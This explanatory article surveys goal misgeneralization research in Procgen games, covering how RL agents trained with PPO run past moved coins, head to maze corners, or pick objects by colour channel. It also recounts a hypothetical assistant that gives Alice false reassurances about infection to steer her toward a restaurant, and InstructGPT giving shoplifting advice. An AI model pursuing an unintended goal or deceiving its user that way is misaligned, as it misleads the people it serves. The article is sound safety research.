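# Goal misgeneralization experiments in CoinRun, Maze and Keys and Chests

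## Background: the games, the agents and the question

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave what they call the first explicit empirical demonstrations of this failure in three simple video games: CoinRun, Maze, and Keys and Chests. They trained agents on many computer-generated levels, then changed where the rewarded object lay or how many objects there were. The agents still dodged obstacles and found their way through mazes, but they pursued the wrong goals. In CoinRun they ran past the coin to the end of the level, in Maze they headed for a corner that no longer held the cheese, and in Keys and Chests they went after more keys than they could use.

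The experiments test what a system learns from reward. Training reinforces behaviour that earns reward on the training levels, and more than one goal can produce that behaviour.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, which in these games is a picture of the screen, and picks an action. The game then returns a new picture and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent's actions earn more reward.

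An episode is one run of the game, in this case one attempt at one level. It ends when the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time. The total reward in an episode is the return, and RL algorithms usually discount it so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and as 0.84 if it needs 17. The agents in the three games trained with γ = 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away still counted for about 90% of its value, and the agents gained only a little by hurrying.

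### The actor and the critic

Reward in these games is rare. An agent may take a hundred steps before it touches a coin, and the return alone does not show which of the hundred steps helped. Actor-critic methods deal with this by training two functions side by side. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates the value V of a state, meaning the return to expect from there on. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the feedback that the actor gets from the critic, the temporal-difference error:

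δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose the critic estimates a value of 6 for the current screen and 7 for the screen after a jump, with no reward in between. Then δ is about +1, which means the jump turned out better than predicted, so training makes the actor more likely to jump on similar screens.

The agents in all three games learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and updating the policy. Copies of the current policy play for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm combines the errors δ into an estimate of each action's advantage, A, which is how much better the action did than the critic predicted. It then makes several passes over this batch of play, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of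 the others.

Big changes can wreck a policy, so PPO limits how much a single batch can encourage. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an action that the old policy took 10% of the time gains nothing further from rising above 12%, or, if it turned out badly, from falling below 8%. Schulman and colleagues tried this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 with no limit at all.

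In the three games, the actor and critic are two outputs of one network and share most of its layers. The critic guides training but never picks an action. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) points out that the actor can therefore choose actions that the critic rates as inferior. Once training stops, neither the critic nor the reward affects the agent's actions. The trained actor takes in a picture that does not include the score and outputs a probability for each action.

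### The Procgen games

The games come from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that OpenAI researchers built. A program makes each level from random choices, a technique called procedural generation. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) wanted to replace the older standard test, a collection of Atari games. Agents in those games meet nearly the same situations over and over, so a high score may reflect a memorized route.

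Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. An agent moved on to the next level after each success and started again after a failure. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers then picked the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) found that agents overfitted surprisingly large training sets in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues later trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. Agents overfitted small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. With enough variety, a policy that responds to what is on the screen earns more reward than one that has memorized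 routes, so researchers expected varied layouts to produce general skill. Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 levels, so a shortage of layouts is unlikely to explain their agents' failures.

In every Procgen game the agent sees a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. The standard agent has no memory and gets one frame at a time. Three of the games matter here:

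- **CoinRun** is a platform game. The player starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms.
- **Maze** puts a mouse in a maze of between 3×3 and 25×25 cells with one piece of cheese.
- **Heist** hides a gem behind coloured locks, with the keys scattered around a maze. Langosco and colleagues adapted it into Keys and Chests, in which the agent earns reward for each chest it opens and uses up one key per chest.

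The CoinRun generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates, the obstacles and the artwork, but it always puts the coin at the far right. The intended goal is to get the coin. An agent that aimed for the far right instead would behave in much the same way on every training level, and adding more levels of the same kind would not change this. Getting to the far right is therefore a proxy goal, meaning one that fits the training levels about as well as the intended goal but can lead to different behaviour in a test.

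In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the screen blanked out to find the score available without real skill. In CoinRun they put that score at 5 out of a possible 10, which suggests that a crude habit can earn an agent about half of the reward even when it cannot see the coin.

### Two ways to fail

A test level is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training levels, for example one in which the coin can be anywhere. An agent can do badly on such a level because it no longer acts competently and dies, gets stuck or wanders, which is a capability failure. It can also do badly by competently pursuing something other than the intended goal, which is goal misgeneralization.

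Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a hypothetical everyday example in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life, and Alice usually meets her friends in restaurants. When the pandemic comes, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant keeps offering a table at the usual place and tries to talk her out of the call, even giving false assurances about infection. It learned to arrange restaurant meetings, when it was meant to arrange meetings the way Alice likes them. If it had garbled her request and booked nothing, that would have been a failure of skill instead.

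Shah and colleagues also produced both failures in one real agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world where a bot showed the way. When they flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was repeatedly penalised. It did so even though, unlike the agents in the Procgen games, it received its past reward as part of its input. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill made the result worse here.

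*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) generalizes the point with an agent that plans using two learned models, one to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to evaluate those outcomes. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the evaluations are systematically wrong, better predictions can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Methods that usually help a system generalize could therefore do harm.

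### Wrong goal or wrong reward

People often confuse goal misgeneralization with reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing, so the agent scores well while behaving badly. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent circled around collecting bonus points and did not finish the race. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the agent scores badly on it. For example, CoinRun rewards the agent only for getting the coin, so an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

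Shah and colleagues attribute the problem to training data in which the feedback was accurate but consistent with several goals. Alignment researchers often use "outer alignment" for the problem of specifying the right objective and "inner alignment" for that of getting a system to pursue the objective it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two problems can occur together, because an imperfect reward can also generalize badly.

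Outside games, it can be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal from correct rewards or was rewarded for the wrong behavior. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting after training meant to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned to be informative even when the information is harmful. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded harmful answers. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations. In Procgen, the game's code defines the reward, so researchers know what was rewarded.

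### How the experiments came about

The distinction between the two failures developed in 2019, in work related to the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In the forum post *2-D Robustness* (30 August 2019), Mikulik proposed measuring robustness along two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". Researchers had usually treated it as a single quantity. With two axes, more robustness is not always better, and the post suggests that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

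The post also concedes that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes, and readers pressed the point in the comments. One can describe almost any failure as success at some peculiar goal, even when a robot fails because its planning breaks down. One commenter replied that people can use evidence beyond the behaviour itself, such as how a system responds to a little extra training.

Two proposals for experiments followed within a month. On 23 September Evan Hubinger suggested training an agent on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then testing it on a larger maze with the arrow moved. Three days later Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests. Chests would be plentiful in training, so an agent would have to do little besides collect keys. In the test, keys would be plentiful. Barnett compared this with the human craving for calories, which served people well when food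 was scarce.

Hubinger also saw that such a demonstration could prove too little. If two goals earn exactly the same reward throughout training, no one should be very surprised when the agent learns the unintended one. This worry applies to CoinRun and the Maze experiments, but less to Keys and Chests, where collecting keys only correlates with reward during training.

Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Sharkey and James Le began working on the idea at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects. jbkjr and Langosco announced the results alongside a preprint on 23 June 2021, calling the phenomenon "objective robustness failures". Krueger joined after the preprint. Rohin Shah suggested the term "goal misgeneralization", and the team adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to keep the field from having two names for the same thing. The finished paper appeared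 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022, three months before the paper by Shah and colleagues from which it took the name.

Earlier discussions had tied the problem to mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for whatever best achieves some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the algorithm that trained it the base optimizer. Langosco and colleagues do not claim to have shown mesa-optimization. An agent could run past the coin using only reflexes for running right and jumping over gaps, without any internal search. The researchers use "goal" to mean an agent's behavioural objective, the goal that best describes what it does, whether or not the network represents that goal.

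## CoinRun: training with the coin at the end, testing with it moved

### The shared training recipe

The agents for CoinRun, Maze, and Keys and Chests all went through the same training. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of the 2022 paper, list these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO, with ε = 0.2 |
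| Training levels | 100,000, at Procgen's "hard" difficulty |
| Length of training | 200 million steps |
| Discount factor γ | 0.999 |
| λ (how fast credit fades) | 0.95 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005, with the Adam optimizer |
| Play per round | 4 workers × 64 copies of the game × 256 steps |
| Updates per round | 3 passes, each in 8 minibatches |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 |
| Network | IMPALA-style convolutional network, no memory |
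| Cost of one run | about 30 hours on a V100 GPU |

Most of these are the defaults that Cobbe and colleagues use for Procgen, but their default for testing generalization is 500 training levels, and Koch and colleagues used 200 times as many.

With these settings, the 256 copies of the game produce 65,536 steps of play per round, so 200 million steps take about 3,000 rounds.

The setting λ controls how PPO credits an action for what happens after it. The algorithm adds up the critic's errors δ from that moment on, giving less weight to later ones:

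A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, an error 20 steps after an action counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, so a jump gets direct credit for a safe landing. Credit for a coin hundreds of steps away reaches the jump mostly through the critic's estimates. The entropy bonus is a small term, separate from the game's reward, that favours some randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

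A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so a filter that responds to a saw can detect one anywhere on the screen. Cobbe and colleagues adopted the image network from IMPALA, an earlier RL system, because smaller networks often struggled with Procgen's variety. An older, simpler network almost completely failed to train. Koch and colleagues left out the IMPALA network's memory component, so their agents act on one picture at a time.

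Seeing only one frame at a time makes CoinRun harder, because a single frame does not show how fast the agent is moving. The original version painted the agent's speed into a corner of the screen, but the Procgen version does not. But Cobbe and colleagues found that showing agents several recent frames at once made little difference to their scores.

### The game in training

In training, the agent starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin by the right-hand wall. It dies if it touches a saw or an enemy, or falls into a chasm. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If the agent neither dies nor reaches the coin, the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

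In the original CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, and they chose the discount factor accordingly. At the start of a level, a coin 500 steps away is worth about 6.1 with γ = 0.999, but would be worth less than 0.1 with γ = 0.99.

The picture is centred on the agent and shows only part of the level. In a long level, the coin is out of sight for most of the run, so an agent that pursues it must first travel right without seeing it.

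In the same paper, one agent met about 2 million levels in 256 million steps, or roughly 128 steps per level. At that pace, an agent trained for 200 million steps would make about 1.6 million attempts, or 16 at each of the 100,000 levels. Every coin the agent collected in training was at the right-hand end.

### What happened when the coin moved

For the test, Koch and colleagues changed the generator to put the coin at a random place the agent could reach. The agent still started at the left and met the same kinds of obstacles.

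The agent generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The episode does not end when the agent misses the coin or reaches the wall, so an agent that arrives there without the coin has nowhere further to go. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Rohin Shah describes the agent as running to the rightmost end and jumping.

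In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing in an agent they trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In one test level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it, still visible on the screen. In training there was always a coin at the wall, so the agent had no experience of this situation. It collected many of the displaced coins, but only slightly more than a crude policy of always moving right.

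Shah and colleagues reproduced the basic result after replacing PPO with V-MPO, another algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value estimate, and giving the network a memory. They trained on almost 100 million levels and averaged their results over 10 training seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each. When the coin lay in the middle of the level, the agents still reached the end and typically ignored the coin. So the behaviour does not depend on PPO, on a single unusual run, or on the agent forgetting a coin that has left the screen. Training on about a thousand times as many levels did not prevent it either, since the coin was at the end in all of them.

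For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent to study what its network had learned. They trained it for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Koch and colleagues trained theirs, and the agent failed only about 1 level in 200. When jbkjr and Langosco ran this published agent on their test levels, it behaved like their own, going past the coin to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin.

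Their check unintentionally removed the display of the agent's speed from the screen. Hilton pointed out in the comments that his team's agent had trained on the original game, which had this display, while the test levels came from the Procgen version. The test therefore differed from training more than jbkjr and Langosco may have realized. The agent could still navigate, though, and Hilton had no doubt that "trying to get to the end of the level" was the best description of the CoinRun agent.

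### One level under two goals

A made-up level shows why training could not reveal which goal the agent learned. The level has a saw, a chasm, an enemy and the end wall, from left to right. The coin is by the wall in training, but in the test it is on a ledge above the path, between the saw and the chasm.

| Situation | "Get the coin" | "Go right" |
|---|---|---|
| **Training:** start, no coin in sight | Move right, where coins have always been | Move right |
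| **Training:** saw, chasm, enemy | Jump or dodge, keep moving right | Jump or dodge, keep moving right |
| **Training:** wall and coin in sight | Run to the coin: reward 10, episode ends | Run to the wall and touch the coin: reward 10, episode ends |
| **Test:** past the saw, coin on the ledge | Jump onto the ledge: reward 10, episode ends | Run on underneath: no reward |
| **Test:** chasm and enemy | Does not get this far | Jump and dodge, keep moving right |
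| **Test:** wall in sight, no coin | Does not get this far | Run to the wall and stay there: no reward |

If the run to the wall takes 120 steps, both goals produce the same actions in training and the same discounted return, about 8.9. PPO learns only from the pictures, the actions, the rewards and the critic's estimates. Two policies that choose the same actions in every training picture earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour either one. In the test, an agent that reaches the ledge after 40 steps gets a return of about 9.6, while one that runs on gets 0.

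Armstrong and colleagues put this into a definition. Let R be the true reward, which the agent earns for the coin, and R′ a reward it would earn for reaching the right-hand end. Write π for the trained policy, and π(R) and π(R′) for the policies that maximize each reward on a given set of levels. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is some R′ for which

- in training, π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)
- in the test, π ≈ π(R′), but π is not close to π(R).

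The agent thus behaves like a maximizer of R′ throughout, and only in training does this look like maximizing R.

The ledge makes this a distinguishing level, one in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward under the intended goal. Placing the coin at random does not always create such a level. If the coin lands on the agent's path, an agent that goes right will pick it up anyway, and an observer cannot infer the agent's goal from its success.

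A miss in a distinguishing level is not conclusive either, because the agent may have lost its skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two checks for this. The researchers measured how well their agents did in levels that do not distinguish the goals, and how much reward the agents would have received if the proxy goal had been the one rewarded. An agent that scores well on both but still misses the intended object has kept its skill and used it to reach the proxy goal.

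The goal also affects which obstacles an agent has to get past. In another level from Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent stayed stuck on the left, short of a group of monsters that it had to get past to go right. An agent trained to pursue the coin, which lay within reach, jumped straight to it and finished the level before the monsters came near.

### Why the agent learned to go right

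Koch and colleagues name two conditions that they think goal misgeneralization requires.

**The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn real skill.** Otherwise it memorizes routes, and the test produces a capability failure. *Understanding RL Vision* reports that CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of unseen levels. The figure rose to about 74% with 1,000 training levels, about 97% with 10,000, and 99% with 100,000. The 100,000 levels in the recipe were therefore enough for the agent to learn to play unseen levels.

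**There must be a proxy that roughly follows the reward in training but diverges from it in the test.** The preprint counts these as two conditions, which brings its total to three.

The two conditions don't make the failure certain, since the CoinRun experiment would have met both even if the agent had learned to go for the coin. Koch and colleagues also think the conditions are easy to meet outside games, because almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies.

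Which goal an agent learns then depends mainly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to favor one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues say that chance also matters, such as the network's random starting weights. They acknowledge that their account shows only that both outcomes are possible, not which one training will produce.

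The preprint offers several reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn, adapted from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*:

- The proxy may be simpler than the true reward.
- The true reward may be sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives it, while the proxy gives a signal often.
- The true reward may be hard to predict except by way of the proxy, while the proxy itself is easy to predict. In such cases a larger network may help, because it can model the true reward better.

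jbkjr and Langosco favour simplicity as the explanation for CoinRun. They suggest that training leads to the policy of going to the end because the actions are simple, since the agent only has to move as far right as possible. Frequency may also help explain the result, because the agent touches a coin at most once per episode but can make progress to the right at almost every step. Even an agent that pursued the coin would have to learn to go right first, because the coin is usually off the screen. Once the coin appears, continuing right is enough to get it, so learning to respond to the coin itself would add little or nothing to the agent's reward.

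The third reason fits less well, because a coin is easy to recognize. Koch and colleagues note that the agent could have identified the reward by a simple visual feature, the yellow coin, and the network in *Understanding RL Vision* contained a feature that responded to coins. An inability to see the coin is therefore probably not why the agents missed it.

These explanations are still hypotheses, because several of the listed biases would produce the basic experiment's only result, an agent that goes right. To tell them apart, experiments would need to make the proxy harder to act on, or the true reward more frequent, without changing the rest of the game.

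### The objection that no error occurred

Hubinger's worry about demonstrations of this kind leads to a stronger objection, that the agent made no mistake. Nothing in training showed that the coin mattered rather than the end of the level. If the designers had wanted an agent that runs to the end, with the coin as decoration, the same training could have produced the same agent, and they would have called it a success. On this view, the low test score reflects a distinction that the designers introduced after training.

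Koch and colleagues argue that the problem is difficult because the coin and the end of the level always went together in training. They grant that it may therefore seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but say that realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies that go along with the reward throughout training but not afterwards. Designers could not detect a wrong goal from training scores, because an agent with the wrong goal scores the same as one with the right goal.

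The reply is convincing from the designers' point of view. The reward was correct and the agent fitted the training levels correctly, but those levels were ambiguous, so the designers still got an agent that does not do what they rewarded. The objection does limit what the result shows about learning. The result shows which of two equally successful behaviours this kind of training produced, not that the algorithm overlooked evidence about the coin, since the training levels contained none.

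Koch and colleagues compare the agent's position with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer what reward an agent is maximizing by watching it act. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that this is in general impossible to do exactly, because infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh later separated two causes. Some reward functions differ only in form. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how an agent should act. Others call for the same behaviour in the situations observed but different behaviour elsewhere, so the observer can tell them apart only by watching the agent in new situations.

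In CoinRun, the agent's training data, a history of actions and rewards, fit several reward functions. Someone inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior can have the same problem, and observing the agent in new situations can help. Similarly, when Koch and colleagues put the coin at a random place in a small share of the training levels, agents ran past it less often.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with an example small enough to check by hand. An AI assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by weighting its price, whether it has a stop and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2, as if she enjoyed expensive flights and flying at night. Both sets of weights predict her two choices correctly,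 because each time she chose the only flight without a stop. When the assistant later has several non-stop flights to choose from, it books her an expensive one at night.

The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning is limited because PPO produces only a policy. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm produces an explicit reward function, and it can be built to keep several candidates and report that the evidence does not distinguish between them. After PPO training, the designers have one agent with a high score, and they cannot tell from that score that an agent that goes for the coin would have done just as well.

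## Maze: position against object, and colour against shape

In CoinRun the coin is off the screen for most of a run, so an agent has to travel right whichever goal it pursues. In Procgen's Maze game the whole maze is visible, so a mouse seeking the cheese could head for it from the first step. Langosco and colleagues ran two experiments in this game. Variant 1, like the CoinRun experiment, tests whether the agent pursues a place or an object. Variant 2 tests whether it pursues an object's colour or its shape, and studies from 2023 and 2026 have since complicated its result.

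### Variant 1: cheese in the corner

Procgen builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with a grid that has a wall between every two neighbouring cells. It goes through the walls in random order and removes each one that separates two cells not yet connected by a path. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells, and many dead ends.

The standard game puts the cheese at a random spot. Koch and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the top right corner, trained an agent, and tested it in the standard game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner. It still favoured the corner when training placed the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. Later work on a maze network found that the network goes to the cheese in some layouts.

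The preprint groups this experiment with CoinRun as cases where the agent follows a simple rule about its actions, such as "move right". The published paper instead describes the CoinRun agent as learning a direction and the Maze agent as learning a location. The later description fits better because the only route to the corner often leads left or down for part of the way, so an agent that just pressed up and right would get stuck. The mazes also vary in size, with padding around the small ones, so the corner isn't always at the same place in the picture.

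Koch and colleagues suggest that training favoured the corner because reaching it takes only simple actions, as in CoinRun. This explanation is less convincing in Maze, since going to the corner and going to the cheese take the same kind of navigation. The corner may be easier to learn for some other reason, but the experiment doesn't show which.

Comparing results on this task requires checking which version of the maze each paper used. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* introduces a new version with a fixed size, randomly placed wall blocks, and the cheese in the top left corner during training. Random blocks can leave several routes between the mouse and the cheese, or none.

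### Variant 2: a yellow line, then a yellow gem and a red line

In CoinRun and Variant 1, the agent could follow either the position of the rewarded object or its appearance, and it followed position. Variant 2 removes position as a clue. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. The test mazes instead had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both at random places, so the agent could go to the object that matched the reward's colour or the one that matched its shape.

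The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went for the gem. Langosco and colleagues report that it did so 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

The agent's behaviour is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted it to collect lines, but correct generalization if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

With 102 trials, a standard 95% interval around the figure runs from about 82% to 94%. The exclusion may also push the figure up a little. There is only one route between any two cells, so one object sometimes blocks the way to the other. Langosco and colleagues left out levels in which the line blocked the way to the gem, but they do not mention leaving out levels in which the gem blocked the way to the line, where an agent heading for the line would run into the gem first.

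The 2021 preprint used different objects. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a yellow gem and tested it with a yellow star and a red gem, and it almost always went for the star. An attraction to gems can't explain both results, because only the agent in the published paper preferred the gem. But the preferred object was yellow and the other red in both experiments, so they can't separate a general preference for colour over shape from something particular to yellow and red.

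### Lines that vanish when the picture shrinks

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran Variant 2 with the original code and found that objects were often missing from the images given to the agent. The game draws each frame at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves each cell of a 25×25 maze 2 or 3 pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The objects that remained were 1 to 4 coloured pixels in size. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

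So in about half of the test levels, the agent could not have chosen the red line by sight. If shrinking hides the two objects independently, the agent sees both in 40% of levels, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent that ignored colour and shape, going to the visible object when it saw only one and otherwise picking at random, would take the gem roughly 65% of the time. On these assumptions, shrinking explains some but not all of the 89%.

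The yellow line must often have disappeared in training too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned to search for a goal it couldn't see, such as by following the left wall. They measured the line and the gem but not the cheese, so it is unclear whether the same problem affects Variant 1.

To get rid of these differences, they simplified the game:

- They drew new lines and gems in eight pure colours.
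- Every maze was 5×5, with no padding, which makes a cell about 13 pixels wide.
- The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.
- In the test, touching either object ended the episode.

A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with about 40 hours for the original, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes.

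### What each colour channel contains

The first agent trained on a yellow line behaved like the original. According to a forum post with the same title as the paper, it reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of test levels and needed 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent acting at random.

In this set-up, 81% is about the strongest preference an agent can show. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they treated 80% as a full preference. The original 89% came from other mazes and left some levels out, so it is not directly comparable with the 81%.

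They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference but were just as capable. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, every agent preferred the gem, and some became much less capable.

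To a person, a green line is no closer to yellow than a red one is. But the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. There is no number for yellow. A yellow pixel has full red, full green and no blue. On a black background, the three grids, or channels, contain the following:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
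| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel alone or the green channel alone, and it earns the same reward either way. Imagine two agents that each rely on one channel and go for whatever looks most like the training line there:

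| Test | Agent using the red channel | Agent using the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Red line | Yellow gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Yellow gem | Green line |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Yellow gem | Yellow gem |

The agent that uses the green channel appears to choose by colour when the line is red and by shape when the line is green, but it follows the same rule in both tests. In the first test, the red line does not appear in the green channel.

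Shape still matters in this account. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that ignored shape would have no reason to prefer the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that red and green lines gave different results because the game's background textures are spread unevenly across the three colour channels, which can make an object stand out more in one channel. As one check, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

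Ramanauskas and Şimşek also had these agents choose between a red line and a green line. Agents were split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If the channel account is right, agents that prefer the green line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in the choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). They had expected a closer match. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape and also preferred green.

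The arbitrary choice of channel therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. This evidence comes only from behaviour, and a more direct test would be to blank out one channel and see which agents can no longer find the line.

Another result in the same paper doesn't fit this account well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because the yellow and red lines look identical in that channel. About half of the agents went for the gem, and the researchers say they cannot explain why. In other tests, agents trained on the red line seemed to steer around green and blue lines, perhaps taking them for walls. A yellow line also appears in the green channel, so some agents may have avoided it for the same reason,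 but no one has tested this.

### The same training, different goals

Two of the 100 agents trained with textured backgrounds, Agent-3016 and Agent-3472, show the role of chance. Their training differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. Each agent is named after its seed. Both were fully capable, but when given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, Agent-3016 went for the line and Agent-3472 went for the gem.

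Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several solutions fit the training data equally well and something incidental decides which one a run reaches. To look for rarer cases, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random play when both lines had a single-channel colour.

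The researchers found such agents by searching a large set of results for oddities, and a search like that will always turn up something. They attributed one agent's cyclical preference among three colours to statistical noise because its choices were close to even (45–50%). But each percentage comes from 1,000 levels, so chance in the test would typically shift it by less than two percentage points. A strong preference like Agent-439's is a real property of that agent.

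Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across ten training seeds, though a January 2023 revision changes "ten" to "multiple". This consistency agrees with the later finding that most agents choose the gem over a red line. But ten runs are too few to rule out exceptions. If 1 run in 20 produced a different goal, ten runs would have a 60% chance of missing it.

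Larger networks vary with the seed too. The forum post on the study cites Sellam and colleagues, who trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds. In one test, the correlation between a copy's occupational gender bias and real-world figures ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. This shows that models trained with different seeds can behave differently in ways that their usual scores don't reveal, though it doesn't show that the copies had different goals.

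### Ranking 24 objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked more broadly whether what an agent trained on can be used to predict which objects it will pursue. They trained agents with PPO to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in 8×8 mazes. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

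The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), giving 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy further on a different red or black object. This gave them 12 single-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents in mazes containing a second object that had no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

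For the tests, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes. That makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

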